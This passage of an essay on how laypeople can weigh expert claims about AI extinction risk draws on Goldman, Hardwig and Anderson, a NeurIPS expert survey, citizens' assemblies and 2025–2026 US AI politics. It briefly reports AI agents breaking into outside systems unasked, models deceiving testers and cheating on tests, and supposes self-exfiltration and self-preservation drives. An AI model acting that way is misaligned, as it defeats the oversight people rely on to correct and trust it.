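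Epstein sympathises with the activists but says he isn't romanticising their story. Laypeople who engage with experts take on some of the experts' culture. An activist who has spent three years learning to talk to researchers may no longer talk, or think, like the patients who sent her. Someone who learned enough about AI to argue with alignment researchers as an equal would face the same problem, and voters might come to see her as another insider.

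### Where the likeness to AI fails

Laypeople have no experience to set against what specialists say about extinction, because nobody has lived through a superintelligence escaping human control. The farmers, by contrast, had kept sheep on those hills all their lives, and the activists had friends who were dying.

Specialists, like laypeople, have no experience with AI systems far beyond today's. Someone who has trained many language models knows how those models behave and has to extrapolate from them. That is still much better than guessing, but it gives experts weaker grounds for dismissing outsiders' views on extinction than a physicist would have in an argument about gravitational waves.

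Events also showed who was right about the sheep, and anyone could see that the bentonite experiment had failed. If a critic's warning about superintelligence is right, there might be nobody left to acknowledge it. Smaller failures can still settle some points. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could break into outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack, but it couldn't show whether people would regain control of a much more capable system.

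The farmers and the patients were also small groups with an unusual experience in common, unlike the public as a whole. People outside AI who resemble them probably know about one part of the problem. Fraud investigators know how people behave when they think nobody is checking, and weapons inspectors know how governments hide things. Engineers who run power grids know which systems nobody can safely turn off. Each could find a mistake in a plan to prevent extinction, though none of them can say how likely extinction is.

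### What AI experts know about AI safety

Many well-credentialed AI experts would struggle to pass a test of background knowledge about AI's dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About 66 percent of the respondents were academic researchers, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

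| Idea | What it means | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
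| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The remaining respondents knew a little about each idea. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence; that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The correct figures are still striking, because instrumental convergence is the reasoning behind one of the five steps in the argument about loss of control.

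Some of this ignorance comes from ordinary specialisation. Forty-three percent of the same respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, and the safety researchers tended to know less about machine learning than the others did. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most didn't recognise the name of the argument for this claim.

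Field found that people who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. He suggests that experts may doubt the danger because they haven't met the arguments. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample complicate the comparison too, because they chose the field and learned its vocabulary as part of the job.

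Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. If so, AI experts as a whole know even less than these figures suggest. The survey is small, but it is good evidence that people can have professional standing in AI without knowing the case for AI risk. Limiting the discussion to people who know that case would exclude many of those who build the systems and include some laypeople who have read two or three books.

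Seventy-seven percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of them therefore supported the concern without knowing the literature, and insiders rarely object when professors do so.

### What citizens do with a few days to learn

Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. More than 1,000 have taken place worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *New Paper* (2026). DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, says growing evidence suggests that they reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned recommendations.

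In 2025 an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland deliberated on AI for four days and produced 20 proposals. Its 40 members were chosen at random to represent the diversity of the population. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control". The word "control" is as ambiguous here as it was in the American polls.

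The project also surveyed 734 residents of the region. The EPFL AI Center reports that 81 percent were concerned about malicious uses of AI and 77 percent about deepfakes. Fifty-seven percent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. That trust should help a university that wants to host an assembly. But a university that does AI research has its own interests, and whoever picks the speakers and the reading can strongly influence what 40 newcomers think after four days.

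The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a shorter, one-day gathering in Edinburgh in spring 2026. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups as well as the wider public. They made recommendations on AI skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. Many of them presumably already knew a good deal about at least one of these subjects, so the event shows little about what people can learn from scratch.

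Both groups produced proposals on complicated subjects in a few days, which suggests that ordinary people can do more than complain about AI. Neither set of proposals centres on extinction, so they are weak evidence about how citizens would handle that subject. An assembly on extinction could let worried and sceptical experts each choose half of the briefing. The organisers could then test members' understanding with questions that both sides had approved.

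The choice of question would also matter. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, finds assemblies appealing but argues that a general commitment to deliberation doesn't show where they suit AI governance. By Collins and Evans's reasoning, 40 randomly chosen people would be well placed to judge how much risk is acceptable but poorly placed to estimate how much there is.

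### A pause above a compute threshold

Suppose an assembly has to decide whether to support a bill that would ban using more than 10^25 operations to train an AI model until an independent body certified that this could be done safely. Leicht used this limit as his example of a demand that goes out of date, and the leading models had already passed it by 2023.

Members can judge some of the bill as soon as they have read it. They can say whether they would wait several years for better medicines in return for a lower chance of catastrophe, and whether it is fair that people who are ill now would suffer most from the delay. They can ask who would sit on the independent body, and object if half its members used to work for AI companies. They can notice that the bill doesn't define "safely", and discuss whether they would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster or insist on one in a million.

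They could understand the number after a weekend's briefing. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as 6 times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24, which is just within the limit. With 20 trillion pieces of text it would need 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed it. Hardly anyone thinks the extra 5 trillion pieces would make the model dangerous, so members would see that the limit is a substitute for danger, which the bill can't measure directly.

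They could also work out how such a limit weakens as methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, after three years a company could use 10^25 operations to build what once took eight times as many. Members might then ask who could lower the limit, and how quickly. The briefing would also have to cover Leicht's objection that the limit ignores the computing a model does while answering.

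British officials eventually stopped relying on a limit of this kind for lamb. They had treated meat just above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram as unsafe and meat just below it as safe. Nisbet reports that in 2010 and 2011 the Food Standards Agency had experts estimate how much radiation people would receive from eating lamb from the restricted hills. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the level normally used as a reference, and the agency ended the restrictions. An assembly might reasonably want the AI bill to measure danger directly too, but nobody can yet calculate a model's risk of causing extinction the way scientists can calculate a person's dose from the becquerels in meat. That is a reason to accept a crude limit for now.

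Other questions need specialists from several fields. A machine-learning researcher could say whether a company might evade the limit by training a small model on the answers of a larger one. An expert on chips and data centres would know better whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. Someone who has negotiated arms treaties could judge whether other countries would sign up, and an economist could estimate what the wait would cost. These people may disagree, and a weekend isn't long enough for members to become good judges of who is right.

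The members can still say what their support depends on. Suppose they would back a pause only if it came up for review every year and inspectors had a good chance of catching a company that cheated. The drafters can write the review into the bill themselves, and they know which specialists to ask about the inspections.

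## How a layperson can judge which experts to believe

Even a well-run assembly would sometimes hear two specialists contradict each other when nobody else in the room could check their work. Most people can't check what experts tell them about most things. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding.

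Hardwig argues that it can be reasonable to believe an expert without understanding the expert's reasons. If a driver has good reason to think a mechanic has done the work needed to find the fault, she has good reason to believe his diagnosis, even if she couldn't follow his explanation. Someone who insisted on checking everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

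Hardwig concludes that a layperson may raise an objection with an expert but should normally accept the expert's verdict on it, even if the objection still seems good to her, because only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is. This applies only within the expert's field, so the Cumbrian farmers had no duty to defer about sheep. She may also refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is lying, protecting colleagues or speaking from self-interest. When experts disagree, Hardwig thinks the layperson must either suspend belief or pick a side on grounds she admits aren't rational.

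If people suspended judgment whenever experts disagreed, nearly everyone would be without a belief about extinction from AI. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks it is effectively zero. Voters who believe neither of them still have to decide how to vote at the next election.

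### Two experts who disagree

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) argues that a novice can sometimes do better than Hardwig allows. Goldman compares her to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence for judging experts: the arguments they offer, the agreement of other experts, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track record.

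A layperson can check some of the statements in an expert's argument, but only another expert can check the rest. In the argument about AI, she can judge for herself whether companies are racing each other, or whether a machine can finish its task after someone has switched it off, but not whether a new training method would make a model accept correction. For the parts she can't check, Goldman suggests watching how the experts argue. If one expert always rebuts the other's evidence and the other never offers a rebuttal, the first probably knows more.

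Goldman admits that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and argues that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert every time unless the expert is also a skilled debater. This is a problem for judging debates about AI, because Yudkowsky has had many years to practise his answers, and a professor who first meets his argument on a panel may stumble only because she is unprepared. A debate can show that someone has no answer, but if both people have one, it gives little reason to prefer the more fluent speaker.

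### Ten warnings or one

The number of experts who hold a view means little unless they reached it at least partly on their own, though counting experts seems safer than judging their performance. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Anyone who has heard the guru learns nothing more about the subject from his followers.

The arithmetic is easier with odds than with percentages. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then hears a warning from an expert who is twice as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it isn't. That doubles her odds to 2 to 99. What a second warning adds depends on how the second expert came to agree with the first:

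odds after both = starting odds × [P(first warns, if real) ÷ P(first warns, if not)] × [P(second warns given the first, if real) ÷ P(second warns given the first, if not)]

If the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first whether or not the danger is real, the last bracket equals 1 and her warning adds no evidence. Goldman points out that her chance of agreeing could be 80 percent or 40 percent, as long as it is the same in both cases.

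If ten independent warnings each double the odds, together they multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten warnings that all repeat one source only double them. The table also includes two cases in between.

| How the ten warnings are related | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All repeat one source | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| The first doubles the odds and each later one multiplies them by 1.2 | 10.3 to 99 | 9% |
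| They come from four independent sources | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| All are independent | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

Experts' denials of the danger are evidence too. If six equally independent experts denied it and each denial halved the odds, the 91 percent probability would fall to 14 percent. A newspaper that prints every warning and few denials will therefore mislead its readers, even if all the warnings are independent.

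Goldman describes two ways a second expert can add something. She may have evidence of her own, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or she may start from the first expert's reasons, look for flaws he hadn't considered, and agree only after failing to find a serious one. Her agreement then adds something because she could have caught a mistake in his reasoning, even though her conclusion isn't original.

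Many insiders have tested the argument for AI risk in this way, and their agreement is some evidence for it. But people who thought they had found a fatal flaw in it were less likely to join the field, so the listener rarely hears from them. Insiders have also read many of the same books and worked for the same few organisations. Their warnings therefore probably count for more than one independent source, but for much less than the same number of independent sources would. Two research teams that separately caught different models cheating on tests would be closer to independent, at least on whether models cheat.

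To find out whether a group of experts reached their views independently, a listener could ask when each became worried, what changed their minds, and whether they disagree with each other about anything important. Ten people who give the same examples in the same order probably got them from one source. If the employees who spoke out after Coxon had reached their views separately, and his example only gave them the courage to speak, their warnings count for nearly as much as if they had spoken first. Their warnings count for much less if his posts persuaded them.

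Levy doubts that outsiders can tell when experts rely on each other too much, because doing so takes detailed knowledge of the field. Scientists constantly and properly depend on each other. A biologist, for example, relies on the theory of evolution without checking it for herself. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues instead that the principle behind Goldman's reasoning isn't true in general. A follower's agreement can be informative if she chose her guru carefully, because her choice is then some evidence that he knows what he is talking about, though a listener seldom knows how carefully she chose.

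The philosopher Dellsén argues that some disagreement among climate scientists gives laypeople more reason to believe that people are warming the planet. If nobody in a field ever dissented, an outsider might wonder whether anyone was free to. But Dellsén was discussing a consensus of 97 percent, and AI experts disagree much more than that.

### Which field is the relevant one

Third parties can vouch for an expert by giving her a degree, a job or a prize. Hinton's Nobel Prize shows how highly other scientists regard his work on neural networks, but the committee didn't check his forecasts about extinction. A credential certifies competence in a particular field, so a layperson has to know which field a question belongs to.

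American courts faced a version of this problem. As Goldman explains, the main test for scientific testimony from 1923 to 1993 was whether its basis had "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". A judge applying that test to extinction from AI would have to choose the field first, and the choice might decide the outcome. When Severin Field asked his respondents how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only a handful of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the same fellowship programme, so they may not have formed their views very independently.

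Each group a layperson might treat as the experts on AI risk has a weakness. Safety specialists have studied the question most closely, but many may have entered the field because they already believed the risk was serious. People who build AI have a stake in the industry, and their technical skill may not extend to judging the technology's effects on the world. Superforecasters are good at estimating odds, but most of them have no special knowledge of AI.

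Some experts also seem to be thinking of different systems. Field found that experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a tool like other software, without goals of its own, that people can turn off if it misbehaves. Those in the other see advanced AI as more like a new species that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Someone in the first cluster may be right about the systems she works with every day, while someone in the second may be right about systems that nobody has built.

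No single field covers the whole question, so it makes sense to ask each expert about the part she has studied. A machine-learning researcher can say how reliably training produces the behaviour that developers want. A security specialist can say how hard it would be for a model to copy itself out of a data centre, and a historian of arms control may know how quickly governments have reacted to new weapons. None of them is an expert on the overall probability of catastrophe, which depends on all these answers and how they affect each other.

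Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts' confident judgements about controversies outside their own fields. Anyone who confidently estimates the probability of human extinction is trespassing to some extent, even if the estimate is zero. A layperson can still ask how the expert combined the parts of her estimate and which parts she took on trust.

### Interests

Information about an expert's interests is often easier to find than information about her competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profits, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers weren't necessarily lying, since an interest can also distort an honest opinion.

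With AI, it is hard to tell how experts' interests bias what they say about the danger. An executive who says his product might end the world is also telling investors that it is powerful, and he may hope for rules that smaller competitors can't afford, but he also invites regulation and protests. Safety organisations need donations from worried people, while an engineer who dismisses the danger may own shares that would lose value if governments imposed a pause. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to win funding, and that outsiders have trouble noticing. If both sides have something to gain, that fact alone gives a layperson no reason to believe one over the other.

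A layperson can judge a warning by asking how likely the speaker would have been to give it if the danger weren't real. Suppose an executive has a 60 percent chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 50 percent chance if it isn't, because warnings are good for business either way. His warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only 1.2, so a listener who started at 1 percent ends up at about 1.2 percent. Now suppose an engineer would lose her job by speaking out, so she has a 20 percent chance of warning people if the danger is real and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. Her warning multiplies the odds by ten and takes the same listener to about 9 percent.

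These figures are invented, but they help explain why a resignation like Coxon's can reasonably impress people more than a speech by his former employer. It would be less impressive if he had a book to sell or shares in a rival company. Giving up a job is better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy, because people sometimes make sacrifices for false beliefs.

### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows that she knows something about eclipses, even to people who don't understand her methods.

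Nobody can build up a record like this on extinction. Suppose there is no slowdown and people are still in charge in 2031. Jurkovic called that outcome a coin toss, and a sceptic who had put the chance of disaster at 1 percent would have considered it about twice as likely. A listener who had found them equally credible should then find the sceptic about twice as credible as Jurkovic. If humanity dies out instead, nobody will be left to revise their opinion in Jurkovic's favour.

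People can check experts' shorter-term forecasts. By the autumn of 2027, everyone will know whether AI agents have taken over the internet, as Amodei feared. He said only that they could, so he wouldn't quite be proved wrong if they hadn't. AI succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than expected, which counts in favour of anyone who publicly predicted rapid progress and against forecasters who were confident it would be slow.

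Forecasting records help with only part of the argument. Someone who correctly predicted what AI would be able to do hasn't shown that she can predict what it will try to do. A single correct prediction may also be luck. If an expert gives many events a 10 percent chance each, about one in ten should happen, and checking that takes dozens of forecasts. A listener who sees only the successes listed on a speaker's website can't check it.

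### Anderson's more hopeful account

Anderson (2011) is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can find out which scientists to trust, so a democracy can base its laws on research that most voters couldn't judge for themselves.

In "Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony" (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson ranks people by expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree and then by scientists from other fields. Scientists who regularly publish in the field rank much higher, and its leaders and major prizewinners are at the top. She also looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, misleading statistics or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Finally, she asks whether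 scientists answer to their colleagues by submitting work for peer review, sharing their data and responding to criticism.

A listener can sometimes judge that last point without any technical knowledge. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils linking one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered. The same test works for AI. A sceptic fails it if he keeps saying that machines have no feelings after someone has explained that the argument doesn't depend on feelings, as does a campaigner who keeps saying that the experts agree after someone has shown her that they don't.

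Anderson tried her method on climate change, and it worked well. A simple web search led to an encyclopedia article, which led to a survey of scientific papers. Seventy-five percent of the papers endorsed or took for granted that people were changing the climate, 25 percent took no position, and none rejected the idea.

Anderson's criteria suit a settled science much better than they suit AI. A search on extinction from AI would rank Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all near the top, though their views are incompatible. Peer review is also less informative here, because safety researchers often don't write papers and companies don't let outsiders examine all of their newest models. Anderson doesn't claim her method can settle such a question, and writes that before a consensus, "the best course for laypersons is to suspend judgment."

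Outsiders can find it hard to recognise a consensus even when one exists. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* supports asking juries what the scientific community thinks instead of making them choose between rival experts, but expresses doubt that lay jurors would find this easy. Levy raises a more basic objection to the criteria proposed by Goldman and Anderson. He accepts that the criteria are good and that people use them, but he thinks they only extend the trust people already have to new sources. They therefore help least when someone has no idea whom to trust or already trusts the wrong people. For example, someone who thinks universities are corrupt will treat a professorship as a reason for suspicion.

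Levy is probably right that the criteria can't help someone like that, but many laypeople start with reasonable trust in scientists. They can suspend judgement about whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 20 percent and still accept that experts haven't agreed it is negligible, which may be all a cautious voter needs to know.

### What speakers should say about themselves

A listener would struggle to discover most of these facts about an expert, but the expert could state them in a minute or two. She could begin by saying which part of the argument she has studied and which parts she accepts on other people's authority. She should also say how she came to be worried. If Bostrom's book convinced her, a listener who has already heard from five of its readers can take that into account. If she watched a model deceive its testers in her laboratory, she has new evidence and should describe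 it.

When an expert gives a probability, she should say what period it covers, what precautions it assumes people will take, and how it compares with other experts' estimates. It would also help if she named a well-qualified person who disagrees with her and explained that person's reasons in terms they would accept. Otherwise, a listener who first hears about a skeptic such as Yann LeCun from one of her opponents may wonder why she didn't mention him.

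An expert who speaks publicly about existential risk from AI should say who pays her, whether she owns shares in an AI company, and whether she has a book or campaign to promote. Less obvious interests matter too, because someone whose friends and career depend on the danger being real would find it painful to change her mind, and so would someone who has spent ten years calling it nonsense. She could also make a few forecasts that anyone can check within a year or two, and mention earlier ones that failed.

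Organisers of open letters could list each signatory's field and employer, and say how many people they asked and how many refused. Soares did something similar when he counted the lukewarm and missing endorsements of his book along with the strong ones.

This candour may make a warning less persuasive, especially against an opponent who admits no doubts. That is a disadvantage for a campaigner, but without the candour the warning would persuade listeners partly because they didn't know things that should have affected their judgement. The same standard applies to people who offer reassurance. An executive who calls extinction from AI science fiction should say what he owns, whether he has studied the argument, and what he expects AI will still be unable to do in a year.

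## What public attention does to AI policy

Voters can find a warning credible and still not vote on it. The opinion they give pollsters is distinct from its salience, which is how much it affects their votes. A senator can safely ignore a belief held by 80 percent of voters if none of them will consider it when voting.

Measures of how much AI mattered to voters in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 differ widely. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites a low figure from October, and Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports an even lower one from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. But the exit poll in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* makes AI look like one of the year's big issues.

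| What voters told pollsters | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% named AI data centres |
| What drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% named AI |
| How much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | NBC News exit poll | 23% said "crucial", 33% a "major" factor |
| Whether they would oppose a new data centre nearby | NBC News exit poll | 76% would |

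In the first two polls people picked a single issue, while in the exit poll they could call any number of things a major factor. Someone angry about her electricity bill could tell NBC in October that the cost of living mattered most, and in November that data centres were a major factor, without changing her mind. The low figures therefore miss people who care about AI as part of another issue. The exit poll probably counts too many people, because few will tell a pollster that something they dislike had no influence on them.

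Most of this attention isn't about extinction. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers.

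People who follow AI policy disagree about how public attention affects it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects it to bring action, because members of Congress will fear voters more than they fear the industry's money. Leicht expects it to bring badly designed law, and would keep the public's attention elsewhere for as long as possible. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that the longer Congress waits, the more pressure builds and the more likely Congress is to respond to a crisis by rushing out a law that protects people too little and still damages the economy. McGuire would legislate before the pressure becomes overwhelming.

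### Mercury, carbon dioxide and ozone

The history of pollution regulation provides a rough test of how public attention affects policy. The LessWrong discussion did not settle whether the Obama administration found mercury easier to regulate than carbon dioxide because mercury got less publicity or because it cost less to limit.

The mercury rule drew more public attention and dispute than the comparison suggests. The Environmental Protection Agency received more than 900,000 public comments before it finished the rule in December 2011. Six months later the Senate voted 53 to 46 against overturning it. States and power companies sued, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4, in *Michigan v. EPA*, that the agency should have considered the cost before deciding to regulate. By then most power plants had complied, and the rule stayed in force. Power plants' mercury emissions fell by more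 than 80 percent between 2010 and 2017, partly because old coal plants closed.

Cost explains the difference better than publicity does. The agency expected the rule to cost $9.6 billion a year, but a coal plant can filter the mercury out of its smoke and keep burning coal. Carbon dioxide is the main product of burning coal, and no cheap filter removes it. In July 1997, before Republican and Democratic voters had moved far apart on the climate, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that asked nothing of developing countries. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a limit on carbon emissions, but the Senate never voted on it.

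The United States did take some action on climate change. The Obama administration tightened fuel-economy standards for cars, and in 2022 Congress approved roughly $370 billion for clean energy and other climate measures, although it repealed much of this three years later. Subsidies were easier to pass than limits because taxpayers bore the cost and no industry had to shut down.

A third pollutant helps distinguish the effects of publicity from those of cost. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, became front-page news after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut them, and the US Senate went on to approve the treaty 83 to 0. The publicity didn't produce deadlock because manufacturers expected to sell substitutes.

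Evidence from three pollutants can't establish a rule, but it is a reason to ask what an AI policy would cost and who would pay. Requiring independent audits and incident reports is like requiring mercury filters, because a company can comply and keep selling its models. Halting the development of the most advanced AI is more like giving up coal, and keeping quiet about a halt wouldn't reduce its cost to the companies.

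### The vote on state AI laws

The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws passed the House in May 2025 while few people were paying attention. Republicans had put it into an enormous tax and spending bill, which passed by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. Inattention let the House pass a measure that most people worried about AI considered terrible, which counts against the view that lawmaking is more careful when it gets little attention.

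Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors then objected to the moratorium, and child-safety groups and Bannon campaigned against it. Senator Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. She briefly accepted a five-year compromise with Senator Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, and then withdrew. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

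The vote count exaggerates how many senators disliked the proposal. Cruz himself voted to remove it after losing Blackburn's support, because there was little to gain from backing a proposal that was going to fail. The public's contribution is also hard to judge, since governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers and would probably have objected anyway. Few of the objections concerned extinction.

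Opponents of the moratorium concluded that public opinion had beaten the industry. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a May 2025 poll in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. Leicht drew the narrower lesson that the opposition worked because it looked spontaneous. The industry kept arguing for a single national standard. Using its own assumptions, a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, nearly all of it in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. In August 2025, a month after the vote, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political network called Leading the Future with about $100 million.

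The victory held in Congress, though Republicans were circulating similar language again by that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

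According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado's governor had already signed a weaker replacement for the state's AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad new AI law that spring, although the trade group had asked him to veto it. Both governors acted after the 99 to 1 vote, so it can't have had much influence on either decision.

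In 2025 the public's side also had the easier task, because it only had to block legislation. A federal bill has to pass both chambers and survive any presidential veto. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) points out that this lets a determined opponent block or dilute a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it. People who want AI regulated now have the harder task of passing one.

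### From Coxon's warning to the election

Attention to the risk of extinction from AI peaked in September 2026, but Congress did very little in response. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. By early December, Congress had still passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

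Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and started reviewing models. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty modelled on those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". A researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which also described the bill as unlikely to pass.

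*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives some support to the fear of hasty law. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system could arguably meet that definition without far exceeding people at anything, and a lawyer might argue that it covers products companies already sell. The summary's other definition, an AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what insiders fear. But the bill does answer one of Leicht's objections to a pause in a single country, at least on paper, by making international agreements and export controls American policy.

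Politicians were more sharply divided over a pause than voters were over data centres. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the day before the bill appeared, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The bill's sponsors come from the left of the Democratic Party. In Politico's September poll, 48 percent of Americans favoured a pause and 31 percent favoured continuing. In the August survey, 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby. But an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams cites found that about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The partisan gap could widen if environmental arguments come to dominate.

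On 29 September Trump and six leading companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord came three weeks after Coxon's resignation and one week after the speech at the United Nations, so public alarm may well have pushed Trump to sign. But several of the companies' leaders had been asking for rules, and a voluntary agreement helps to put off a compulsory one. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The accord provides no legal penalty for missing those dates.

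AI companies' backers funded campaigns on both sides. Public First, which wants stricter rules and receives funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, but many of them were in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. The two groups fought hardest over a New York primary in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost after Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Protests from OpenAI's employees later led Brockman to cancel a planned second donation of $25 million.

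Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October industry groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) found in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks had largely stopped giving direct support to candidates in most general elections. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who went on to lose his race, also changed position. He had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that an automatic system was still issuing some of them.

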